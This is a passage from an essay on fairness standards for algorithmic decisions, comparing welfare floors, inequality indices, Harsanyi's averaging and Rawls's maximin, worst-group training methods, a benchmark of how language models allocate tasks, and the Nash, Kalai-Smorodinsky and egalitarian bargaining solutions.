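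One could reply that only proportional differences matter, so a gap of 1 is less serious when everyone has more. This is reasonable for incomes, where 0 means no income. It is less convincing for benefits, where the zero point depends on the constant that the designer adds to the benefit function.

The same problem affects methods that limit inequality directly. In *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022) look for the most accurate classifier whose inequality stays below a chosen cap. They measure inequality with generalized entropy, a family of indices that Speicher and colleagues had proposed for measuring unfairness. When α is between 0 and 1, generalized entropy ranks benefit distributions in the same order as the Atkinson index. Jin and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, a classifier's inequality on that data is close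 to its inequality in the whole population, which is a more direct guarantee than a welfare floor provides. But they require even a false negative to have a benefit of at least 1, and a cap on inequality means little unless the scale of the benefits is justified. For example, if 80 of 100 decisions are correct and there are ten errors of each kind, the Atkinson index at α = 0.5 is 0.11 with benefits of 0, 1 and 2, but 0.014 with benefits of 1, 2 and 3.

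### Favourable decisions for everyone, or for a fixed number

Heidari and colleagues include a table of the predictions that would be best by each standard if accuracy did not matter. For social welfare, the best choice is the most favourable prediction for everyone, whether or not perfect prediction is possible. For the Atkinson index, perfect predictions are best if they are possible, and otherwise the best choice is the favourable label for everyone.

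That last entry is too general. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants would repay a loan, and a lender wrongly approves one applicant and wrongly refuses one. With the basic benefit function and α = 0.5, the Atkinson index is 0.001, but it would be 0.029 if the lender approved everyone. Approving everyone reduces inequality only when the lender would otherwise wrongly refuse enough applicants.

A lender with money for only 50 loans cannot approve all 100 applicants. This limit also fixes the average benefit, because under the basic formula, ŷ − y + 1, total benefit depends only on the number of applicants, the number who would repay and the number of loans. Proposition 2 then applies exactly, and higher welfare means less inequality. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants would repay. If the lender gives 45 of the 50 loans to people who would repay, instead of 40, average utility at α = 0.5 rises from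 0.94 to 0.97 and the Atkinson index falls from 0.11 to 0.06.

However, in this case the welfare floor adds nothing to the goal of accuracy. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that when a decision maker has to use a fixed capacity in full, the best rule by every standard measure of error is to give the resource to as many people with a positive label as possible, such as borrowers who would repay. This rule is also best by Heidari et al.'s measure, since replacing a wrongful approval with a correct one always raises average utility. The most accurate lender will therefore meet any floor that can be met.

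An accurate predictor can still distribute a resource unevenly between groups. Bachmat and Livni Navon simulate a predictor whose scores vary more in one group than in another, for example because it has better information about that group. If only 1 per cent of the population can get the resource, most recipients come from the group with more varied scores. An average over individuals doesn't reflect this imbalance.

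When the budget is limited, a welfare floor can also make equality harder to achieve. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a paper on environmental policy, describes a policy that had little disparity between groups but gave them less benefit than they could have had. The paper then adds the condition that the low-poverty group do at least as well as under a welfare-maximising policy with a 20 per cent budget. A fair policy that met this condition needed a budget of at least 30 per cent.

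The results are more encouraging when a designer maximises a welfare function directly. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) uses the COMPAS data to study recourse, the steps a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision, when many people need the same limited capacity. Lowering the welfare function's exponent from 1 to 0.01 moved capacity towards vulnerable people and reduced total welfare by 3.4 per cent. This suggests that, when capacity is fixed, a designer can give weight to equality with little loss of total welfare. The study does not replicate the 2018 experiments, because it has no welfare floor and concerns a different decision.

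### What the floor guarantees each person

The NeurIPS reviewer, who doubted that the measure is an individual notion of fairness, also thought Heidari and colleagues should not advertise the method as a way to bound individual-level unfairness. The floor would apply to each person's utility only if α were minus infinity.

Some arithmetic, which is not in the paper, shows how little the floor guarantees. If n people have an average utility of at least τ, their total is at least nτ. The most that everyone except the worst-off person can contribute is (n − 1) times the maximum utility, u_max. The worst-off person's utility must make up the rest:

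lowest utility ≥ nτ − (n − 1)u_max

This bound is above 0 only if τ is more than (n − 1)/n of the maximum. With ten people, the floor must be above 90 per cent of the maximum to guarantee that everyone gets something. With 100 people it must be above 99 per cent, and with the 5,278 people in the COMPAS data, above 99.98 per cent. A floor on the average therefore protects each person less as the population grows.

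A floor of τ on average welfare limits the share of people who can have a utility of 0 to at most 1 − τ/u_max. On the COMPAS scale with a floor of 0.9, that is 35 per cent when α is 0.8, 27 per cent when α is 0.5, and close to 10 per cent when α is close to 0. A lower α lowers the limit because wrongful favours then make up for fewer wrongful refusals. But the limit doesn't determine who has a utility of 0, and it may be the same kinds of people every time.

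A designer could instead require a minimum benefit for each person. In linear regression this is no harder to compute, because each person's benefit is linear in the weights and the problem stays convex. But it can greatly reduce accuracy. If the model badly underpredicts one person's label and cannot distinguish that person from many others, it has to raise the predictions for all of them.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using 2,387 people's preferences between language model responses. They estimated each person's utility from their choices between pairs of responses, and set it to 0 for a model that chooses at random. The model with the highest average welfare left some people below 0, so random choices would have been better for them. Individual floors prevented this,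 but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of the decrease was due to a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

The floors work by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a fixed set of features captures what people care about, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption. Still, each person has their own minimum, and gains for other people cannot make up for a shortfall.

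## Should the average or the minimum be maximised?

A regulator who wants to protect the worst-off applicants could go beyond setting a floor and adopt maximin, which favours the rule under which the worst-off person fares best. Rawls defended a version of maximin for the main institutions of a society. Harsanyi argued that someone behind the veil of ignorance would maximise average utility instead. His examples make a strong case against maximin as a general principle for single algorithms, but they do not show that only the average matters. Machine learning researchers mostly apply maximin to groups, partly because the individual who appears worst off in a dataset may appear so because of a recording error.

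### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi made the argument for the average in a short paper in 1953 and in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Someone who prefers capitalism because they would be rich under it is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, they have to choose as if they were equally likely to end up in anyone's place. Their expected utility is then the average utility, so maximising it means choosing the option with the highest average. Among the four lending rules in the earlier example, that is P, which gives the three applicants 1, 6 and 10.

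P may look like a reckless choice for someone who could end up with 1. Harsanyi answers that the utilities already reflect caution, because he measures them by the gambles people accept. If I prefer a certain £4,000 to an even chance of £10,000 or nothing, then £4,000 has more than half the utility of £10,000 for me. Giving the low utilities extra weight would count my caution twice.

Rawls objected that people's attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that the risks people are willing to take show how much things matter to them. Someone who would take large risks to get a university education must want it very much. This reply relies on the Bernoulli premise described earlier. If some people dislike risk itself, we can infer less from their gambles about how much they want the prize.

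### Rawls's case for the minimum

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls also puts people behind a veil but gives them no probabilities. They do not know what their society is like or what place they have in it. Harsanyi would let them treat every place as equally likely, but Rawls thinks ignorance is too weak a basis for this when the decision is so important and people have to justify it to their descendants.

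Rawls does not recommend maximin for uncertain choices in general. He gives three conditions that together make it reasonable:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could turn out in ways that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the choice of basic principles for a society meets these conditions to a high degree. Under the principle of average utility, some people might lose important liberties if others gained enough from the loss. Rawls's own principles guarantee everyone the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Subject to these guarantees, the difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

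Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Similarly, someone who follows maximin behind the veil is acting as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi sees no possible justification for that belief.

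This shows that maximin is a strange way to estimate one's chances, but Rawls can say that nobody behind the veil should be estimating them. He thinks that assuming equal chances indirectly assumes the principle of utility. Harsanyi partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the equal chances can also be read as a moral principle that gives everyone's interests the same weight. On that reading, the veil represents impartiality. But maximin is also impartial, since it gives priority to the worst off, whoever they are. Settling the dispute therefore requires a further assumption about risk or priority.

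Rawls has another objection to averaging, which does not depend on probabilities. I can reasonably accept a painful treatment now to be healthy next year, because I will get the benefit myself. According to Rawls, utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as if the people in it were one person. When a lender moves from rule S to rule P, the total rises, but the first applicant loses and gets none of the gain.

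Rawls adds that people could not honestly promise to accept such losses over their whole lives. He also thinks a society would be unstable if it relied on its least fortunate members to accept worse prospects for the sake of people who already had more.

Harsanyi answers that this objection applies even more strongly to maximin, since many people may have to give up something important so that one person can gain something trivial. Under Q, which gives the applicants 4, 4 and 5, the second and third applicants lose three units compared with S, and the first gains only one. But the two who lose still have at least as much as the first applicant, whereas under P the person who loses is the one who already had least. This seems to me a good reason to give the worst off some priority, but it does not show that their priority should be absolute.

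### Large gains and trivial losses

Harsanyi's main argument against maximin is a series of examples. In one, you have a choice between a tedious job in New York, where you live, and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, with a tiny chance of a crash. Under maximin, you should stay in New York, however small that chance and however much better the Chicago job. This is a convincing objection to maximin as a rule for everyday decisions, but Rawls had already said that maximin is not suitable for uncertain choices in general. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he also distinguishes this decision rule from maximin as a standard of distributive equity, and argues for the standard without relying on the rule.

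In another example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is the less fortunate of the two.

However, this depends on identifying the worst-off person before the treatment. Suppose dying now has a utility of 0, a few more months 1, and a full recovery 10. If the healthy patient gets the drug, the utilities are 10 and 0. If the cancer patient gets it, they are 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 either way, so maximin ranks the two options equally. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the utility of the better-off patient in each case, which favours giving the drug to the one who would recover. The example therefore works only if the cancer patient counts as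 worse off even when the other patient dies of pneumonia.

Harsanyi's education example is harder to answer. A society can spend its spare resources either on teaching mathematics to an exceptionally talented person or on training for a severely disabled person. The training would bring only a trivial improvement, such as learning to tie shoelaces. Maximin favours the training, and would do so even if thousands of people had to give up their education for it.

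Rawls discusses a similar problem using two options with two possible outcomes each:

| Option | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 | n |
| Safe | 1/n | 1 |

If n is 1,000, the risky option gives 0 or 1,000 and the safe one gives 0.001 or 1. Maximin still selects the safe option because its minimum, 0.001, is more than 0. Rawls accepts that at some point choosing the safe option becomes irrational. He replies that real societies do not face such choices, because equal liberties, fair opportunities and a competitive economy keep inequalities within limits. In 1974 he added that maximin was a "macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients.

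Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense" and asked how many people a decision would have to affect before different moral principles applied. The problem also arises on a large scale. A health service has to decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to those who are most seriously ill, and this choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. I think Harsanyi's question misses part of Rawls's point, which is that a society's main institutions shape people's prospects from birth. But the health service example is still a problem for Rawls, because healthcare can shape people's prospects too.

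The objection is also more serious for algorithms than for societies. Rawls can appeal to facts about how a just economy works, but no similar facts limit the options of someone who designs a classifier. Changing a model slightly to help the applicant who is hardest to predict could lead to wrong decisions about hundreds of others.

### Between the average and the minimum

Many welfare functions lie between these two positions, including some of the power means described earlier. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, relate such functions to attitudes to risk. If pᵢ is the probability of becoming person i, someone behind the veil maximises

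p₁φ(u₁) + p₂φ(u₂) + … + pₙφ(uₙ)

The function φ represents their attitude to the risk of becoming one person or another. If φ is a straight line, they rank options by average utility, as Harsanyi proposed. If φ flattens as utility rises, as a square root does, they also care about how equal the utilities are.

Maximin is the limit as aversion to risk grows. Suppose φ(u) = −u^(−γ), where a higher γ means more aversion, and two people have utilities of 1 and 3. When γ is 1, the worse-off person accounts for 75 per cent of the score. When γ is 5, they account for 99.6 per cent, so changes in the other person's utility barely affect it.

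Rawls did not want his argument to depend on an unusual dislike of risk, and people behind his veil do not know their own attitude to risk. But he accepted that a sufficiently cautious version of averaging would distribute economic benefits in much the same way as the difference principle. Harsanyi accepted that maximin could be a useful approximation in practice, partly because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people's utilities. If a maximin study recommended a top tax rate of 50 per cent, Harsanyi would conclude that the best rate is no higher than that, and perhaps a little lower.

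Heidari and colleagues cite Rawls for the veil of ignorance but reason as Harsanyi does. Because their exponent α is above 0, a large enough gain for one person can always make up for another's loss. If the numbers in Rawls's example are benefits for two people, maximin never prefers the risky option, but their measure does once n reaches 3 when α is 0.5, or 123 when α is 0.1.

Giving people vetoes is another way to choose between standards, and it avoids picking one person's attitude to risk. *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’* (2020) applies this to income distributions in a society whose members have different attitudes to risk. The result is maximin if every member can veto the acceptance of a distribution, and the geometric mean if every member can veto its rejection. The designer still has to decide what a veto can block, and that decision determines the standard.

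### Does Rawls's principle apply to a single algorithm?

The difference principle is about primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people want whatever their other goals. It concerns people's life prospects under what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social institutions. A model's prediction error is not a primary good, and one company's hiring software is not a society's basic structure. Rawls warns in *A Theory of Justice* that the same principles may not work for private associations or smaller groups.

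There is also a problem with applying maximin separately to each system. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that satisfying the principle in every individual situation does not guarantee that society as a whole satisfies it. Suppose Ana and Ben are both subject to a lender's algorithm and an employer's algorithm, and their utilities from the two add up:

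| Rules | Ana's utility from lender + employer | Ben's utility from lender + employer | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even rules in both | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| Uneven rules in both | 2 + 8 = 10 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 10 |

The lender and the employer would each choose the even rule, because it raises the minimum in their own system from 2 to 3. But Ana and Ben would both be better off if neither chose it.

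This example depends on Ana doing badly with the lender and Ben doing badly with the employer. If Ana did badly with both, the uneven rules would leave Ana with 4 and Ben with 16, and the even rules would be better for the worst-off person. The second case may often be more realistic, since lenders, employers and insurers can use overlapping information about people. Raising the minimum in each system could then help the worst off in society too, but testing this would require data from more than one system.

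Some algorithms may also be important enough to count as part of the basic structure. If a government used one system to set everyone's taxes and benefits, the system would affect people's prospects much as a tax code does. Even then, someone would need to assess its effects together with those of housing, employment and other institutions.

A designer could also defend maximin for a particular algorithm without claiming that Rawls's theory covers it. Rawls's three conditions are still a useful guide. Designers often have data on how many people will get each outcome, so they do not face the deep uncertainty that Rawls describes. But some outcomes, such as a dangerous medical error or wrongful imprisonment, may be unacceptable. The case for maximin is much weaker when the algorithm chooses which advertisement someone sees.

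### Training for the worst-off group

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, treats a model's loss on each person as the harm it does them. Ordinary training then minimises average harm, and maximin training minimises the largest harm to any person. Rigobon connects the two with this formula, in which ℓᵢ is the loss for person i:

L(λ) = (1/λ) log[(e^(λℓ₁) + e^(λℓ₂) + … + e^(λℓₙ)) / n]

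L is close to the average loss when λ is close to 0, and approaches the highest loss as λ grows. Training with L gives more weight to people with higher losses. If three people have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the third gets 54 per cent of the weight when λ is 1 and 97 per cent when it is 5.

Most machine learning research that draws on Rawls applies maximin to groups instead. The designer calculates the average loss in each group and minimises the highest of these averages. Rigobon describes this as being Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. A common way to do it is to repeat three steps:

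1. Calculate the model's average loss in each group.
2. Increase the weights of the groups with higher losses.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. If we multiply each weight by e raised to the group's loss and rescale them to sum to 1, the weights become 0.40 and 0.60. The next model update therefore gives more weight to the second group's loss. If that loss stays higher, the group's weight continues to rise.

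*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) addresses the problem of user groups that shrink over time. If a speech recognition system works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them will stop using it. The system then has less data about them, so it may get even worse for those who remain. Ordinary training can make this worse because a small group has little effect on the average loss. Their method instead limits the loss of any group above a minimum size, without needing to know who belongs to which group. In a text autocomplete task, this made users in the minority group more satisfied.

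If the groups are known, a designer can use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains directly for the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that this was not enough for large neural networks. Such networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so every group's training loss is close to zero and there is no worst group to prioritise, but they can still do badly on new cases from a small group. Adding stronger limits on overfitting raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

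Diana and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, treated training as a game between a learner who reduces the weighted error and an opponent who shifts the weight towards the worst-off groups. They gave examples in which the minimax approach was much better than requiring equal error rates, because that requirement made some groups worse off and benefited nobody.

Training for the worst group does not always close the gaps between groups. According to Rigobon, once the highest loss is as low as it can be, either the model cannot predict the worst-off person any better, or several people are tied for worst and helping one would hurt another. The same reasoning applies to groups. Two tied groups have no gap between them, but if one group's loss cannot fall below 0.3 and the other's is 0.1, a gap of 0.2 remains. Removing it would require making predictions worse for the second group,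 which would be levelling down.

The gap between two groups' losses can grow even when both groups gain. If a better model reduces their losses from 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.35 and 0.10, the worst-off group is better off, but the gap widens from 0.15 to 0.25. Rigobon found that, on several real datasets, more complex models could improve both the average outcome and the worst-off person's outcome. Rigobon also found evidence that equalising average losses between groups can conflict significantly with helping the worst-off individuals.

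*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang et al., 2022) compared nine training methods. Those designed to help the worst-performing group did no better than balancing the training data, and those that equalised performance did so by making it worse for every group. This is only one medical application, but the result is a good reason to compare worst-group training with a simpler alternative before using it.

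Some researchers use "Rawlsian" for a standard other than maximin. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that work when data on race or gender is missing, defines Rawlsian fairness as minimising the variance of average utility across groups. This is an equality standard, which would favour rule R in the earlier lending example, whereas maximin favours rule Q.

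### When one person decides the result

The minimum depends only on whoever has the least, so a single record can determine which model is best. Suppose a hospital must choose one dose of a drug for 100 patients. All of them need 50 milligrams, but someone has mistakenly recorded one patient's need as 500. Minimising the average squared error gives a dose of 54.5 milligrams, while minimising the largest error gives 275, which is halfway between the lowest and highest recorded needs and dangerously high for every patient.

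Statisticians often discard such extreme cases. Rigobon points out that a Rawlsian cannot do so routinely, because the person with the extreme record may really be the one the model serves worst. If one patient did need 500 milligrams, that would be important to know. But Harsanyi's objection applies even when the data are correct, since a dose of 275 would leave all 100 patients with an error of 225, which is a large error to impose on the others to halve one person's.

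Averaging within groups reduces this problem, since one mistake has little effect on the average of a large group, but it does not help if the worst-off group consists mostly of mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that an algorithm that has to find the worst-off group by itself may collect the cases that the model misclassifies. Giving these cases more weight may do nothing for a disadvantaged community, and it can make the model sensitive to outliers. They also note that performance can fall significantly if there are too many groups.

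Large groups have the opposite problem, because their averages can be high even when some members do very badly. A lender could raise the average utility of the worst-off group by helping its most successful members and ignoring the rest. Whoever chooses the groups also determines whose bad outcomes count. If nobody can identify suitable groups, a finite λ in Rigobon's formula is a reasonable compromise. It gives the worst-off people more weight, but a single person does not determine the result unless λ is very high or their loss is extreme.

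### What people choose behind a veil

Harsanyi and Rawls both made claims about what a rational person would choose, and researchers have tested what people actually choose. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members were unequally advantaged. The assistant could either maximise the group's total or give priority to the worst-off members. Only some participants knew their own position in the group.

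Participants who did not know their own position were more likely to prioritise the worst off than those who did. Their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain this, and they mentioned fairness more often in their reasons. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. This is some evidence against the idea that people behind a veil of ignorance favour the worst off only because they fear being among them.

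However, the participants did not have to choose between Harsanyi's and Rawls's exact principles, and giving priority to the worst off is compatible with many views between maximising the average and maximising the minimum. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) offered groups a wider choice of principles for distributing income. Most groups chose to maximise average income subject to a guaranteed minimum for everyone, and maximin was very unpopular. The two results are compatible if people want to protect the worst off without always putting their interests first. Popularity does not make a principle right, but these results count against Rawls's expectation that people would care little about gains above a secure minimum.

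### How language models allocate resources

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 large language models allocate work in a simulated community. Over roughly 100 rounds, each model assigned question-answering and mathematics tasks, which counted as work opportunities, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The study measured efficiency by correct answers relative to cost, and equality by one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone receives the same number and close to 1 when one recipient gets nearly everything.

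They concluded that most models had a strong utilitarian tendency, because they favoured productive recipients and accepted a lot of inequality. The simple strategies they used for comparison make me doubt this description:

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model by combined score) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model by combined score) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
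| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Favour the recipient with fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Favour the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

All 20 models distributed tasks less equally than random choice did, but none came close to the efficiency of favouring the most efficient recipients, so they did not do very well by a utilitarian standard. The highest efficiency any model achieved was 69.46. Random choice also had a higher combined score than 15 of the models.

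Efficiency here also differs from the recipients' total welfare. The benchmark measures a recipient's welfare by the number of tasks it receives, so the total is the same whichever recipient gets a task. A utilitarian who cared only about that total would have no reason to favour the most productive recipients.

The study does not test maximin either. Giving three recipients 1, 1 and 4 tasks produces a Gini coefficient of 0.33, and so does giving them 0, 3 and 3. Maximin favours the first allocation because its worst-off recipient gets one task rather than none.

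The models' allocations were also easy to influence. Limiting the length of the models' answers made the allocations more unequal, while threats or temptations in the prompt could make them more equal but less efficient. Newer models may behave differently, but an organisation that uses a language model to allocate resources should state which welfare standard it wants and check the results, since the model's default behaviour may not follow any consistent standard.

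## How does maximin divide a surplus?

Before applying maximin, a designer has to decide whether the worst-off party is the one who ends up with the least or the one who gains the least. The difference matters in hiring, because a person with no other prospects gains from almost any job. Fish and Stark point out that maximin would make a firm and a job candidate split the benefits of working together equally. This is correct in the case they describe, but if the candidate has much worse alternatives than the firm, equal gains can leave the candidate with a very low wage.

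### An even split

In Fish and Stark's hiring game, a firm offers a candidate a wage w between 0 and 3, which includes benefits as well as salary. If the candidate accepts, the payoffs are:

- firm: 2 − w
- candidate: w − 1

The firm needs to fill the job and the candidate needs work. An unmet need is worth −1 to either of them. A wage of 1 offsets this for the candidate, who breaks even. If the candidate rejects the offer, each party gets its outside option, whatever the rest of the market provides.

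The firm's and the candidate's payoffs add up to 1 at every wage. Fish and Stark call this total the surplus, meaning what the two gain by cooperating. The average payoff is always 0.5, so a wage of 0 and a wage of 3 are equally good under a standard that maximises average welfare.

Maximin favours a wage of 1.5, which gives the candidate and the firm 0.5 each, or half the surplus. At a lower wage, such as 1.2, the candidate has the smaller payoff, 0.2, so raising the wage would raise the minimum. At a higher wage, such as 1.8, the firm has the smaller payoff, also 0.2, so lowering the wage would raise the minimum. Fish and Stark mention the even split as a result that would not be blatantly unfair in their sense.

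The argument assumes that a unit of payoff is worth as much to the firm as to the candidate, and that the firm's payoff matters in the same way as the candidate's. Fish and Stark doubt whether a firm should always count as a moral agent, since it may not represent an individual. Someone who cares only about people would want to know who owns the firm and who buys from it. If the owners are much richer than the candidate, maximin among people would favour a wage above 1.5, as long as the firm still made the offer.

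### Payoffs and gains

The even split also ignores outside options. Suppose the firm could hire an equally good worker for a wage of 1, and the candidate's only other offer pays 0.2. Without a deal, the firm would get 1 and the candidate −0.8. (These numbers and the calculations that follow are not in Fish and Stark's paper.)

The two parties would get 0.2 in total without a deal and 1 with one, so they gain 0.8 by cooperating. Maximising the smaller gain raises each party's payoff by 0.4. The firm ends up with 1.4 and the candidate with −0.4, so the wage is 0.6. The candidate is better off than without the job, but the wage does not cover their need.

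A wage of 1.5 would give the firm only 0.5, less than it could get by hiring someone else. Unless someone could force it to pay that much, it would reject the candidate, who would get −0.8. A designer who wants to maximise the smaller payoff therefore has to consider which wages the firm would accept. The highest is 1, at which the candidate breaks even.

| Rule | Wage | Firm's payoff | Candidate's payoff |
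|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the smaller payoff, ignoring outside options | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximise the smaller payoff among deals both would accept | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Maximise the smaller gain over outside options | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

All three rules are versions of maximin. Outside options limit which wages both parties will accept, and that is their only effect if the designer compares final payoffs. If the designer compares gains, outside options are also the baseline from which gains are measured, so the candidate's poor prospects lower the wage within those limits.

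Under the rule of equal gains, any improvement in the candidate's outside option raises the wage by half as much. For example, if unemployment benefits raised the outside option from −0.8 to −0.4, the wage would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. The rule produces the even split when both parties have the same outside option. If both had an outside option of −1, for instance, the wage would again be 1.5.

### Three bargaining solutions

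Economists call the pair of outside options the disagreement point. They have proposed many ways to choose a deal once they know the disagreement point and the possible payoffs. Three are especially well known:

- The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain over the outside options.
- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

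In the hiring example, all three solutions give a wage of 0.6. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, (1 − w)(w − 0.2), which is highest halfway between 0.2 and 1. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each party gets half of the most it could gain, which is 0.8 because the candidate would accept a wage as low as 0.2 and the firm would accept one as high as 1.

The solutions agree because the possible payoffs lie on a straight line, where every unit the firm gives up goes to the candidate. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes the same case, in which two bargainers can pay each other and their utilities rise in proportion to money, so each ends up with the same profit.

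The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree for a more general reason. Neither depends on the units in which we measure each party's utility, so we can rescale the payoffs until the two parties are in identical positions. An efficient solution that treats identical parties alike must then select the midpoint. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that every solution with these properties gives each party at least half of its best payoff on such a triangle. The egalitarian solution does depend on units, and agrees with the other two here only because the firm and the candidate trade payoffs one for one.

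Even on a straight line, the agreement depends on what counts as the most a party could gain. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, counts only deals that neither party would refuse, but also mentions a variant that counts every possible deal. Under that variant, the firm's best wage is 0 and the candidate's is 3, so their largest possible gains are 1 and 2.8. Giving each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain sets the wage at about 0.79. The candidate gets a higher wage because the variant counts a wage of 3, which no firm in this position would offer.

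### The axioms that separate them

All three solutions treat parties in identical positions alike, and none selects a deal if another would make both parties better off. They differ in which other axioms they satisfy, and these differences affect the outcome when the possible payoffs do not lie on a straight line or the parties' units differ.

Kıbrıs compares the solutions using the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff t, between 0 and 1, on the country's imports from the Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The table gives the tariff each solution selects.

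| Union's payoff | Country's payoff | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 − t | √t | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2(1 − t) | t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Doubling the Union's payoffs changes only the egalitarian tariff. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are scale invariant, so their deals do not depend on the units of anyone's utility. This makes sense if utilities only describe a person's choices between gambles, as Nash assumed, because the same choices fit many different scales.

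Nash's solution is scale invariant, so it does not depend on how one person's gain compares with another's. In one of his own examples, Bill and Jack barter nine small objects, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 units and Jack a gain of 5. If Jack kept the toy that he gives up in this bargain, their gains would be 8 and 6. A rule that maximises the smaller gain would rank this outcome higher, but Nash's solution maximises the product of the gains, which would fall from 60 to 48. For Nash, comparing Bill's 12 with Jack's 5 is meaningless because the units are arbitrary.

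Maximin requires us to compare different people's utilities. According to *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021), scale invariance arguably rules out the utility comparisons we need to assess fairness. This is a serious objection to treating the Nash solution, which is scale invariant, as a standard of fairness. But the need for these comparisons also means that the egalitarian solution is only as good as our ability to make them.

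The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions respond differently when the set of possible deals changes. Nash's solution satisfies contraction independence, which means that if two people would choose a certain deal, they should still choose it when some of the deals they did not choose become unavailable. This seems reasonable, but it implies that someone's best possible outcome has no effect on the result unless it is the outcome they get.

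Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms leads to their solution instead. They replace contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new deals become possible and the other party's best outcome stays the same.

The Nash solution violates this requirement in a simple example. Suppose a firm and a worker can make a deal worth 0.75 to each, or one that gives either of them 1 and the other nothing. They can also choose between deals by lottery. The Nash solution gives each of them 0.75. Then a new technology adds a deal worth 1 to the firm and 0.7 to the worker. The Nash solution switches to this deal because the product of the two payoffs is higher, so the worker loses 0.05 even though no option has disappeared. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each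 of them about 0.77, using a lottery between the new deal and the one that gives the worker 1.

Chen and Hooker point out that monotonicity is not always desirable, since a new option may help one party a lot and hurt another only a little. In the example, the firm gains 0.25 under the Nash solution and the worker loses 0.05, which many people would accept if the units were comparable and the worker was not badly off. The egalitarian solution gives a stronger guarantee than Kalai and Smorodinsky's, because no party loses when new deals become possible, even if those deals change a party's best possible outcome.

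### Should a bad outside option count against someone?

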